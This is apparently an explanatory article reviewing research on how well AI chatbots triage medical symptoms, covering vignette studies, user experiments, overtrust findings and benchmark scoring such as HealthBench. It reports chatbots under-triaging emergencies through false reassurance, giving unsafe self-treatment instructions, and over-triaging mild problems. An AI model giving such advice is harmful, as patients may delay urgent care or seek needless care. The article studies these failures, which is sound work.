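|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter (the exact prompt) | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free text looked worse. On the emergency vignettes, the same six models had an under-triage rate of 17% or 50%, depending on how the researchers asked the questions and scored the answers.

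When the diabetic man reported only his symptoms, a typical answer said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. The researchers had told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. That left "be seen today", and because the scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", the judges usually gave it a C, which counted as under-triage. Yet a man with ketoacidosis who followed the advice would find high ketones, or find that he couldn't test for them, and go straight to hospital. When the researchers gave the models the same message and asked them to choose a letter from the scale, all 12 responses chose the emergency department.

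Every free-text answer that counted as a miss on these four vignettes received a C. Conditional advice was also common across the whole set, where the researchers' keyword count found that 60% of free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that stops after one message scores such answers before the patient can reply.

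The asthma case is harder to excuse. When given only the symptoms, the models typically told the man to be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. That is much better than waiting two days, but he could choose a clinic that may be unable to treat a severe attack. Even with the exact prompt, the models recommended the emergency department in only 4 of 12 responses. The other eight were the only errors the six models made on the four vignettes in that format.

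One doctor on the research team reviewed a small sample of answers without seeing the judges' scores. The researchers had picked many of them because the judges disagreed. The doctor rated 20 of 23 answers as safe. The doctor's own choice of urgency fell within the original study's accepted range for only six of 15 contested answers. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the cases ChatGPT Health missed.

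This disagreement matters because the asthma vignettes account for most of the original result. Without the symptoms-only asthma vignette, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would fall from 52% to 38%, and without either asthma vignette it would fall to 16%. The argument for removing the symptoms-only vignette is stronger, because a man who can still talk normally might reasonably start at an urgent care clinic. The fuller version adds the raised carbon dioxide, and one reviewer's opinion is weak evidence against calling that an emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small and too unusual to show that the models' advice is safe.

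### Why the researchers narrowed their claim

The title of the paper's March version said that evaluation format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The current title says "not only", a change made after the replication contradicted the idea that letting models answer naturally restores their performance. The first experiment also had two weaknesses. It removed the model's background instructions along with the requirement to answer with a letter, so either change could have affected the results. Its ketoacidosis patient had also gone three days without insulin and was much sicker than the original patient, which made the condition easier to recognise.

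Even the replication can't separate differences in advice from differences in scoring, because the model generates a new answer for each format. A model that writes "be seen today" in one run and picks D in another may have given different advice. The experiment shows that the measured rate depends on the format, but not that the advice was equally good in all four formats.

The six models' 17% also can't be fairly compared with ChatGPT Health's 52%, because the replication used one variant of each vignette and the original figure pools 16. On the matching four messages, ChatGPT Health made one error, or 25%. In a smaller check using all 16 variants of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in all eight variants without a misleading remark but in only one of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 chose it in all 16. The replication left out these remarks,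 so its figure may be too low for some models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. Their results cast doubt on 52% as a general rate for such models but do not show that the product was safe.

### Inside the models

The follow-up study *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, May 2026) looked for the point inside a model at which the answer format makes a difference. It used the same 60 cases and three small open models, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. When the patient's wording stayed the same, the smaller Gemma was 17 percentage points more accurate in free text than when it had to choose a letter. The larger Gemma was 10 points less accurate in free text and Qwen 7 points less accurate, although chance could explain the Qwen result.

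The researchers trained probes, like those Basu and colleagues used, to detect from a model's internal numbers whether a case might be an emergency. The probes were nearly perfect while the models processed the patient's description, with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. Just before the model chose its answer letter, the score fell to 0.87 in the smaller Gemma, 0.84 in the larger one and 0.53 in Qwen, close to guessing. The features active at that point mostly concerned the multiple-choice instructions rather than the patient. The researchers conclude that the multiple-choice format probably affects how a model turns its reading of the case into an answer more than it affects the reading itself.

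Part of this result was unavoidable, because these models process text in order and the instruction to answer with a letter came after the patient's description, so it could not have changed how they processed the description. The probes' scores also fell by similar amounts just before the free-text answers, so the fall alone can't explain why the two formats gave different results. When the researchers altered the internal features linked to the format, at most two of 60 answers changed.

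The smaller Gemma often chose B when the correct answer was C. In a simpler and more informative experiment, shuffling which letter stood for which action raised its accuracy from 55% to 70%, close to its free-text score. Some of its errors apparently came from that particular answer key, which no patient would see. It is unknown whether the large models behind commercial chatbots have the same problem, because researchers outside the companies can't inspect them in this way.

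### Other cases, other error rates

Four more studies tested chatbots on different illnesses and under different rules. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases and made the chatbots choose one of four letters. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 50 cases in Chinese, three times each, and let them answer freely. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) also allowed free answers in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used 150 questions about breathing and the lungs. Harada's *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (2026) tested one small model on 30 Japanese vignettes.

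| Study | Models | Emergency cases | Emergencies under-triaged | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 5.5% | 23 too low, 763 too high |
| Cai and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.8-MAX, DeepSeek V4, Kimi 3.0, Ant Afu | 25 | 0% to 6.7%, by model | 44 too low, 54 too high |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | 50 | 8%, 16% and 22% | 41 too low, 29 too high |
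| Harada | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 99.7% to 100% | Only too low |

In the Japanese study, GPT-4o mini usually recommended self-care for a sudden severe headache, a swollen face with throat discomfort, and bleeding that would not stop. Those answers would be dangerous as medical advice, but the test may have measured the model's prediction of how an ordinary person would react. The prompt told the model to behave as a layperson and to avoid diagnosis and treatment advice, and it had to choose from ten actions that included asking relatives and searching online. Harada set the acceptable answers from published literature without having clinicians judge the cases, and GPT-4o mini was a small, old model by 2026. The model often said to act immediately while recommending an action that was far too weak, so a scorer who looked only for urgent language would have passed those answers.

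The urological study comes closer to ordinary use because Cai and colleagues used the chatbots' own websites, on 15 August 2026, and sent each case without added instructions. Two urologists scored the answers. Across the six chatbots, only 6 of 450 responses to emergencies failed to send the patient to the emergency department, and four chatbots missed none. Most errors were about whether a milder problem needed a clinic visit or could be watched at home. Some cases included misleading reassurance, so textbook descriptions alone don't explain the good result. However, the scale had only three levels, and every case came from one specialty.

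Claude Opus 4.8 made five of the six misses. One involved possible Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection of the tissue around the genitals. The patient was a 58-year-old with diabetes who had numbness and swelling in the area and a low fever. Claude attributed the numbness partly to nerve damage from diabetes and recommended a clinic visit "today or tomorrow", with emergency care only if the fever, swelling or pain got worse. As in the asthma case, the model noticed a warning sign and found a harmless explanation for it. Conditional advice like this isn't always safe. The diabetic man with ketoacidosis could check his ketones at once, but this patient would have had to wait for the infection to spread before the advice called for emergency care.

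Chatbots can also give dangerous instructions while recommending the right place for care. For a patient with a trapped foreskin that was already cutting off the blood supply, Kimi and DeepSeek correctly recommended the emergency department but also explained in detail how to push the foreskin back himself. The urologists considered this unsafe because repeated attempts could delay treatment. Overall, they found dangerous errors in 3.1% of responses, more than twice the share of responses to emergencies that failed to recommend the emergency department.

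Similarly recent chatbots did worse in the respiratory study, which tested them in July 2026. Of the 50 emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Respiratory doctors scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. When an answer gave conditional advice, they scored the part that applied to the symptoms in the question, which is fairer than ignoring every condition.

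But the published numbers don't add up. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation in 42 of the 50 emergencies and one that was not urgent enough in 4, which leaves 4 responses. These can't be over-triage, because nothing is more urgent than an emergency, so they must have contained no clear recommendation. Yet the paper counts only 2 such responses from ChatGPT-5.5 across all 150 questions. The counts for the other two chatbots have the same problem. The study therefore deserves less weight than its careful design suggests. A September paper with the same lead author, *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used much the same method and found under-triage in 17% of high-risk questions for ChatGPT and 27% for Gemini. Several of the same researchers produced both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

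In the psychiatric study, by contrast, almost every error was too cautious. Cases that needed an assessment within a week got the right letter only 20% of the time. These chatbots also had to choose a letter, and this did not make them underestimate urgency in general, which is useful evidence in the dispute over format. When they missed an emergency, they often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but gave the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence as a reason to wait a day or two. They reported high confidence in all 23 misses, but also in 96% of all answers, so the rating was almost useless as a warning.

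The messages in that study were unusually complete. A language model wrote them to include every fact needed for triage, and they typically ran to more than 500 words. Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked 50 clinicians to rate the urgency of the cases, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Where clinicians agreed that a case was an emergency, the chatbots under-triaged it in 8.1% of responses, somewhat more than the main figure.

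### Current chatbots and real emergencies

Recent general-purpose chatbots recognise most emergencies when one message contains the important facts. The urological and psychiatric studies support this across many models, and even in the respiratory study, the best chatbot under-triaged fewer than one emergency in ten. An under-triage rate near 50% is not typical of recent models under those conditions. The emergencies they miss often involve a patient who still seems fairly well, or a warning sign with a plausible harmless explanation. Chatbots also commonly over-triage mild problems, but the rate varies too much between studies for a single figure to be useful.

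It is less clear whether the models are improving. The psychiatric study gave the same test to four pairs of models, each pair an older and a newer version from the same product line. Two of the newer models detected more emergencies, by 4 and 7 percentage points, one detected 4 points fewer, and one showed no change. The low miss rate in the urological study may reflect newer models, but the cases were also different. The latest test was in August 2026, so none covers models released since. None tested the revised health features that OpenAI began rolling out in July, either. The product tested in January has since changed, and the test would have to be repeated to show whether the change fixed the asthma advice or the banners.

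None of the studies measures how often chatbots give real people the wrong advice. Measuring this would require real conversations, in which people leave out symptoms and misapply advice, and a record of what each illness turned out to be. It would also require knowing how common emergencies are among the people who ask. Test sets probably contain far more emergencies than ordinary use does. Half of the urological cases and a third of the respiratory questions were emergencies.

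A hypothetical example shows how the share of emergencies a chatbot misses affects the risk for people it tells to stay away from hospital. Suppose 2% of people who describe symptoms have an emergency, and the chatbot unnecessarily sends 5% of everyone else to hospital. If it misses 8% of emergencies, about 0.2% of the people it doesn't send to hospital have one. If it misses 52%, about 1.1% do. If 10% of users have an emergency instead of 2%, these figures rise to about 0.9% and 5.7%.

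With the earlier threshold of 2%, only the last figure is clearly too high for an average user. But the average is a poor guide to the risk for the man with asthma. His inhaler has failed four times, so his risk is much higher than that of most people who get the same advice.

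## What do patients do with the answers?

The man with the tight chest decides for himself whether to go to hospital. A chatbot that does well on complete vignettes may still fail him if he doesn't mention that he smokes, or if he remembers only the reassuring part of the reply. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to watch people use chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues did so in a randomised experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

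### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. Their combined lists became the reference answers for diagnosis.

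Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a disposition and named every condition that influenced the choice. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group and counted a diagnosis as correct if any of the named conditions was on the doctors' list.

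They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and had software check how often the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right disposition, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
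| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models. Whichever chatbot they used, fewer than 34.5% of their final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right disposition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that at most about 48% of the control group's answers named one. All four groups chose the right disposition about equally often. Overall, 43% of their choices were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

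The fall from 95% to under 35% drew the most attention, but part of it may come from the scoring. An answer succeeded if it included one correct condition, so longer lists were more likely to succeed. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition probably names more. The disposition scores are easier to compare because each answer contains only one choice. On these, the models alone averaged 56.3%, about 13 points higher than the participants, and the gap for Llama 3 was small enough to be due to chance.

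In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the work, warned that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". The physician Sumant Ranji went further in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, concluding that patients should not use publicly available models for diagnosis or triage at all. The experiment only partly supports that advice, because people who searched the web instead were better at naming what might be wrong, including the more serious possibilities, but no better at deciding where to go for care.

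### Where the information was lost

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so in the rest the participant had no relevant suggestion to pick from. To see why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

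The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency line, although the participants were all in the UK.

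Two people given the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second answer was wrong even without the mention of sudden onset, because the three symptoms they both described are together a warning sign of meningitis, which is also an emergency.

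Even more was lost after the chatbot replied. At most about half of the participants whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition could have included one in their final answer. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The software counted every condition in a reply, perhaps including some that the chatbot mentioned only to rule out, but a participant who understood such a reply should still have done better than random picking.

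Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, a senior author, as saying "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". Some participants limited the help they could get by asking narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. Others coped well, including one who steered Llama 3 back to the right diagnosis after it misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

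Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time. Their scores poorly predicted which scenarios real people found difficult.

The participants were also acting as patients. They earned £2.25 each and had to pick the important facts out of a page that also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts without reading about it, and might describe the pain better. They might also be too frightened to read a long reply carefully. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

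### What happens when the chatbot asks the questions

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests, but doubted that people would necessarily get better results with them. The best test would be to repeat the experiment with current chatbots. A larger trial has since examined what patients leave out, one part of the problem.

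*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) tested five versions of a Google chatbot through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The 13,917 participants described symptoms they actually had. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible conditions. Two of these asked the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history, such as when the symptom started, where it is and what makes it worse, and the other two chose their own questions.

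A list counted as accurate if one of its top five conditions matched the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a clinician. The versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% when the model chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. All five versions ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from how the chatbot ran the conversation. That model was already old by the end of the trial.

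Clinicians also read 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. When only one of the two lists contained the reported diagnosis, it was the chatbot's about two and a half times as often as the clinician's. The clinicians were at a disadvantage, though, because they couldn't examine the patient or ask further questions.

Only 1,228 participants, or 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Some had received it before the conversation and may have described their symptoms with it in mind. Google's researchers were also testing their own company's system. The trial didn't score advice about urgency. Most importantly, it scored the chatbot's list and not the user's understanding of it. In the Oxford experiment, participants often left a chatbot's correct suggestion out of their final answer, and better interviewing wouldn't necessarily fix that.

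### How a fluent explanation affects trust

The man with the tight chest can't check an answer's medical reasoning, so a well-written explanation of a muscle strain may convince him even if he is having a heart attack. Anne Reinhardt of LMU Munich, who did not take part in the Oxford experiment, says in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* that people trust chatbots quickly because they are easy to reach and sound convincing, whatever the quality of the content.

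*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly. In the experiment, 300 people without medical expertise rated answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform. The rest came from a language model, and other doctors had sorted these into accurate and inaccurate answers. The participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice, including advice that would have led them to seek unnecessary care.

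PsyPost's *startling study finds people overtrust ai generated medical advice* points out that doctors answer on such forums voluntarily and may not give their most thorough answers there. The ratings therefore show that people can trust an inaccurate answer as much as a doctor's ordinary forum reply, not that they prefer AI to a doctor who is trying hard. The comparison with an ordinary reply is closer to the choice someone searching online faces.

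People trust chatbots less when they know that they are using one. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) reports experiments in which people had weaker intentions to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. The participants in the Oxford experiment knew that they were using AI, and many left its correct suggestions out of their answers. But one justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Afterwards, the GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although it had been worse at naming relevant conditions. Telling people to trust chatbots less could therefore make them discard more good advice, so they need a way to recognise which answers deserve trust.

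### Trust in the doctor

Ding and Wang followed their 48 interviews with a survey of 546 Chinese adults in January 2026. Respondents rated their trust in sources of health information on a scale from 1 to 5, giving doctors an average of 3.82, AI chatbots 3.66 and search engines 3.26. People who thought more highly of the AI's help also tended to trust doctors more, with a correlation of 0.49.

The researchers proposed two explanations. The AI's assessment may agree with the doctor's, which makes the doctor seem more reliable, or it may help the patient understand the doctor's reasoning. They estimated the contribution of each by multiplying two associations. Each additional point in the AI's quality rating was associated with 0.69 points more agreement, and each point of agreement with 0.15 points more trust, so agreement accounts for 0.69 × 0.15, or about 0.10 points of trust. Understanding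 accounts for 0.65 × 0.20, or 0.13 points. Neither explains the remaining 0.25 points.

The researchers measured these associations at a single point in time and didn't adjust for other differences between respondents. People who are generally trusting, or who tend to give high ratings in surveys, would produce much the same pattern. The survey also had no comparison group of people who hadn't used AI. Its most serious limitation is that it included only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, so it was less likely to include people who stayed home because a chatbot had wrongly reassured them.

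One person interviewed had a flare-up of gum disease late at night and learned from a chatbot that rinsing out the infected area might relieve it. The next day, the dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient was afraid of extraction and asked to try rinsing first, and the dentist agreed. Without the chatbot, the patient might not have known that rinsing was an option.

Another patient had radiating pain that the chatbot suggested could be shingles. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. The breast turned out to be healthy, and a second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. The patient then trusted the first doctor less. That seems unfair, because checking the breast may have been sensible when there was no rash. If the chatbot had been wrong, the same confidence in its diagnosis could have led the patient to refuse an important examination.

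Many interviewees hid their use of AI because they feared the doctor would take it as a sign of mistrust. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient arrived with a diagnosis can't correct it, and may not realise that the patient has described the symptoms to fit it. Interviewees who told their doctors generally reported getting fuller explanations, although they may have been the ones with approachable doctors.

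### How the answers can do harm

The most dangerous result is false reassurance, as when a chatbot tells the man with the tight chest to rest for a week and he stays home instead of going to hospital. Chatbots sometimes give such advice in tests, but there is little direct evidence of how often people act on it. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes a study by Zada and colleagues in which experts and laypeople both judged ChatGPT's answer correct for only 31% of 94 deliberately incomplete questions. The study did not measure whether anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late as a result.

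Excessive caution also wastes money and time and causes worry. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (2026), three publicly available models tended to recommend immediate or same-day assessment for some milder problems in patients on combined cancer treatment, when the guideline called for a review within 24 hours. The Oxford experiment found no clear sign that chatbots alarmed people more than web searches did. A randomly chosen GPT-4o user had a 53.6% chance of rating the case as more urgent than a randomly chosen member of the control group did, counting ties as half, but the researchers did not consider this difference significant. Several of Ding and Wang's interviewees said that chatbots worried them less than search engines, which had led them to imagine the worst.

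Patients can also treat themselves based on an answer. Ding and Wang's interviewees asked about wound care, pain relief and non-prescription medicines, which is usually harmless and often useful. The best-known case of serious injury concerned diet rather than symptoms. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, August 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

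The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online and ate it for three months. The doctors could measure the bromide and watch him recover as it left his body. They never obtained the conversation, so they had only his account of what the chatbot had written. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning.

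When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it does not establish what he asked or was told. News coverage was less careful, and Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth reported putting the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, though he criticised what their answers left out.

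### Evidence of benefit

For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is a web search or no advice at all. Ding and Wang's interviewees turned to AI when they couldn't get time off work, lived far from a hospital, faced long waits or were embarrassed by a symptom. Some who usually put off seeing a doctor said a chatbot had persuaded them to go. One had expected a problem to clear up by itself until the chatbot advised against delay and recommended a major hospital. Others learned which hospital department they needed, or arrived with a list of questions they would previously have thought of only on the way home.

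This is good evidence that people find chatbots useful, but weaker evidence that they end up healthier. The interviewees were volunteers, and two thirds were 25 or younger. Most lived in cities, so we can learn little from them about places with hardly any doctors. A chatbot could help most in those places, but there may be nobody available to correct its mistakes.

The cancer study adds to the evidence that chatbots recognise most emergencies in written cases that include the important facts. The researchers described patients to three models and asked whether each patient could safely stay at home. They deliberately did not tell the models which triage guideline they would use for scoring. All three models identified every urgent case, and none advised self-care for a high-risk patient. Someone having cancer treatment who develops a fever at night and isn't sure whether to call the hospital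 could benefit greatly from being told to ring at once.

### Why nobody can give a total

Counting harms and benefits would require comparing what people did with what they would have done without the chatbot. Lawsuits over delayed treatment involve the same comparison for individual patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 20,000 of them have an emergency. Without the chatbot, 6,000 of those 20,000 would have waited too long. The chatbot persuades 2,500 of the 6,000 to go in time, but it also reassures 1,500 people who would otherwise have gone. Dangerous delays fall to 5,000, even though the chatbot has harmed 1,500 people. If it had instead persuaded 1,500 and reassured 2,500, delays would have risen to 7,000.

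Reports of individual cases aren't enough to distinguish between these situations. Someone who was wrongly told to wait may later blame the conversation, while someone who went to hospital early may never learn how close they came to staying at home. Success stories are selective too. Bean and colleagues cite a news report in which ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to, but families who tried the same thing and learned nothing are less likely to make the news.

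Medical records don't help much either, because patients often don't tell their doctors that they used AI. The companies that hold the conversations usually don't know what the illness turned out to be. Researchers can link chatbot conversations to patients' medical care on a small scale. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept diaries in which they submitted their chatbot transcripts and summarised their discussions with their doctors.

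A randomised trial could estimate the overall effect, but it would have to be very large. In the invented example, the chatbot reduces dangerous delays from 0.6% to 0.5% of users. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

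With p1 = 0.006 and p2 = 0.005, n is about 86,000 people per group. The researchers would have to follow all 172,000 long enough to learn who had been seriously ill, and keep the control group from asking a chatbot during that time. The large SymptomAI trial obtained a clinician's diagnosis for only 1,228 people.

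## What do current tests catch, and what do they miss?

A trial large enough to weigh a chatbot's harms against its benefits could take so long that the chatbot would be out of date by the end. Developers need results within days, so they mostly score written answers.

### Adding up points

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known test of this kind, in 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. OpenAI had 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, write separate scoring criteria for each conversation. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, put the total at 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

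Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model judge reads the conversation and the reply, and decides for one criterion at a time whether the reply meets it. Criteria with negative points describe faults, so a reply loses points by meeting them. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula for one conversation:

score = (points for all the criteria the reply meets) / (total of the positive points).

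The model's result is the average over all conversations.

Suppose the man with the tight chest gets one of two replies. The thorough reply discusses his symptoms at length and advises him to book an appointment this week. The blunt reply is "This could be your heart. Go to the emergency department now." An invented set of criteria might score them like this:

| Criterion | Points | Thorough reply | Blunt reply |
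|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to go to the emergency department now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mentions that the cause could be his heart | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lists symptoms that mean he should call an ambulance | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Asks whether it hurts to press on the spot | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tells him to avoid exertion for now | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains other possible causes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 3 | 3 | 3 |
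| **Total** | **40** | **30 (75%)** | **20 (50%)** |

The thorough reply scores much higher, although it misses the one criterion that could save his life. A physician could add a criterion that deducts 10 points, the largest penalty allowed, for telling him to wait. Even with that penalty, the thorough reply would tie with the other reply at 50%.

Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score of any reply that omits something critical to safety. With a cap of 30%, the blunt reply would score higher. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a stricter test, PhysicianBench, which covers work in electronic patient records. It has 670 checkpoints across 100 cases, and a model gets credit for a case only if it passes every checkpoint in that case. Good style therefore can't make up for a dangerous omission, but a minor omission also fails the reply.

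Ismail and colleagues tested for this problem with five difficult cases written by clinicians, scoring answers against criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 80 to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32 to 42% of the critical ones. In one case, all three models missed evidence against ongoing fluid overload in a patient admitted with heart failure. A blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680 since admission.

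The researchers call the result an inversion of clinical priority, but there were only ten trivial criteria. The models did about as badly on criteria with weights of 3 and 4, meeting 24 to 46% of them, as on the critical ones. The results by subject are more informative. All three models met every criterion on style and seven of the eight on following instructions, but only 28 to 42% of those on reasoning. The study shows that a well-presented answer can lack the decisive point. It doesn't show how often that happens to patients, because the researchers kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, and the cases were written for clinicians. A single obstetric case also accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that all three models missed.

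HealthBench's average score could also hide such failures. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in an open-source collection, lists 482 conversations about emergency referrals, just under 10% of the total. If a model that scored 60% throughout dropped to zero on all of them, its overall score would fall by less than 6 points. The same page sorts the criteria into five categories: completeness (39%), accuracy (33%), awareness of context (16%), communication (8%) and following instructions (4%). There is no separate category for source support or faithfulness.

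### Longer answers, other judges

A long reply has more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria. Inspect Evals reports that physicians writing without AI scored 0.13 on the benchmark, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60. The physicians may have scored lower simply because they wrote shorter replies, so the scores are poor evidence that o3 was more than four times as good as a doctor.

OpenAI now adjusts for length. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a HealthBench reply loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter. The blunt reply would gain about 12 points, which still leaves it well behind a thorough reply of 2,000 characters. The card gives these scores, which OpenAI corrected on 22 September after finding that it had set up the tests of Astra wrongly. Unadjusted scores are in brackets:

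| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of the most difficult conversations, and Consensus uses only 34 criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. On the full HealthBench, Astra scores higher than GPT-5.5 with the adjustment but lower without it.

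OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", meaning that disagreements over the criteria and errors in the scoring leave little room for better models to score higher. That is plausible, but scores would also flatten if the models had stopped getting better at these conversations. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, which it introduced in April 2026, because gains on it have better predicted gains on the company's other tests.

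Astra scores 13 points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a large improvement. But the test consists of 525 conversations between clinicians and a model, and clinicians ask in medical terms and know which findings to include. The test that best separates the newest models therefore doesn't measure how well they advise a worried man at home.

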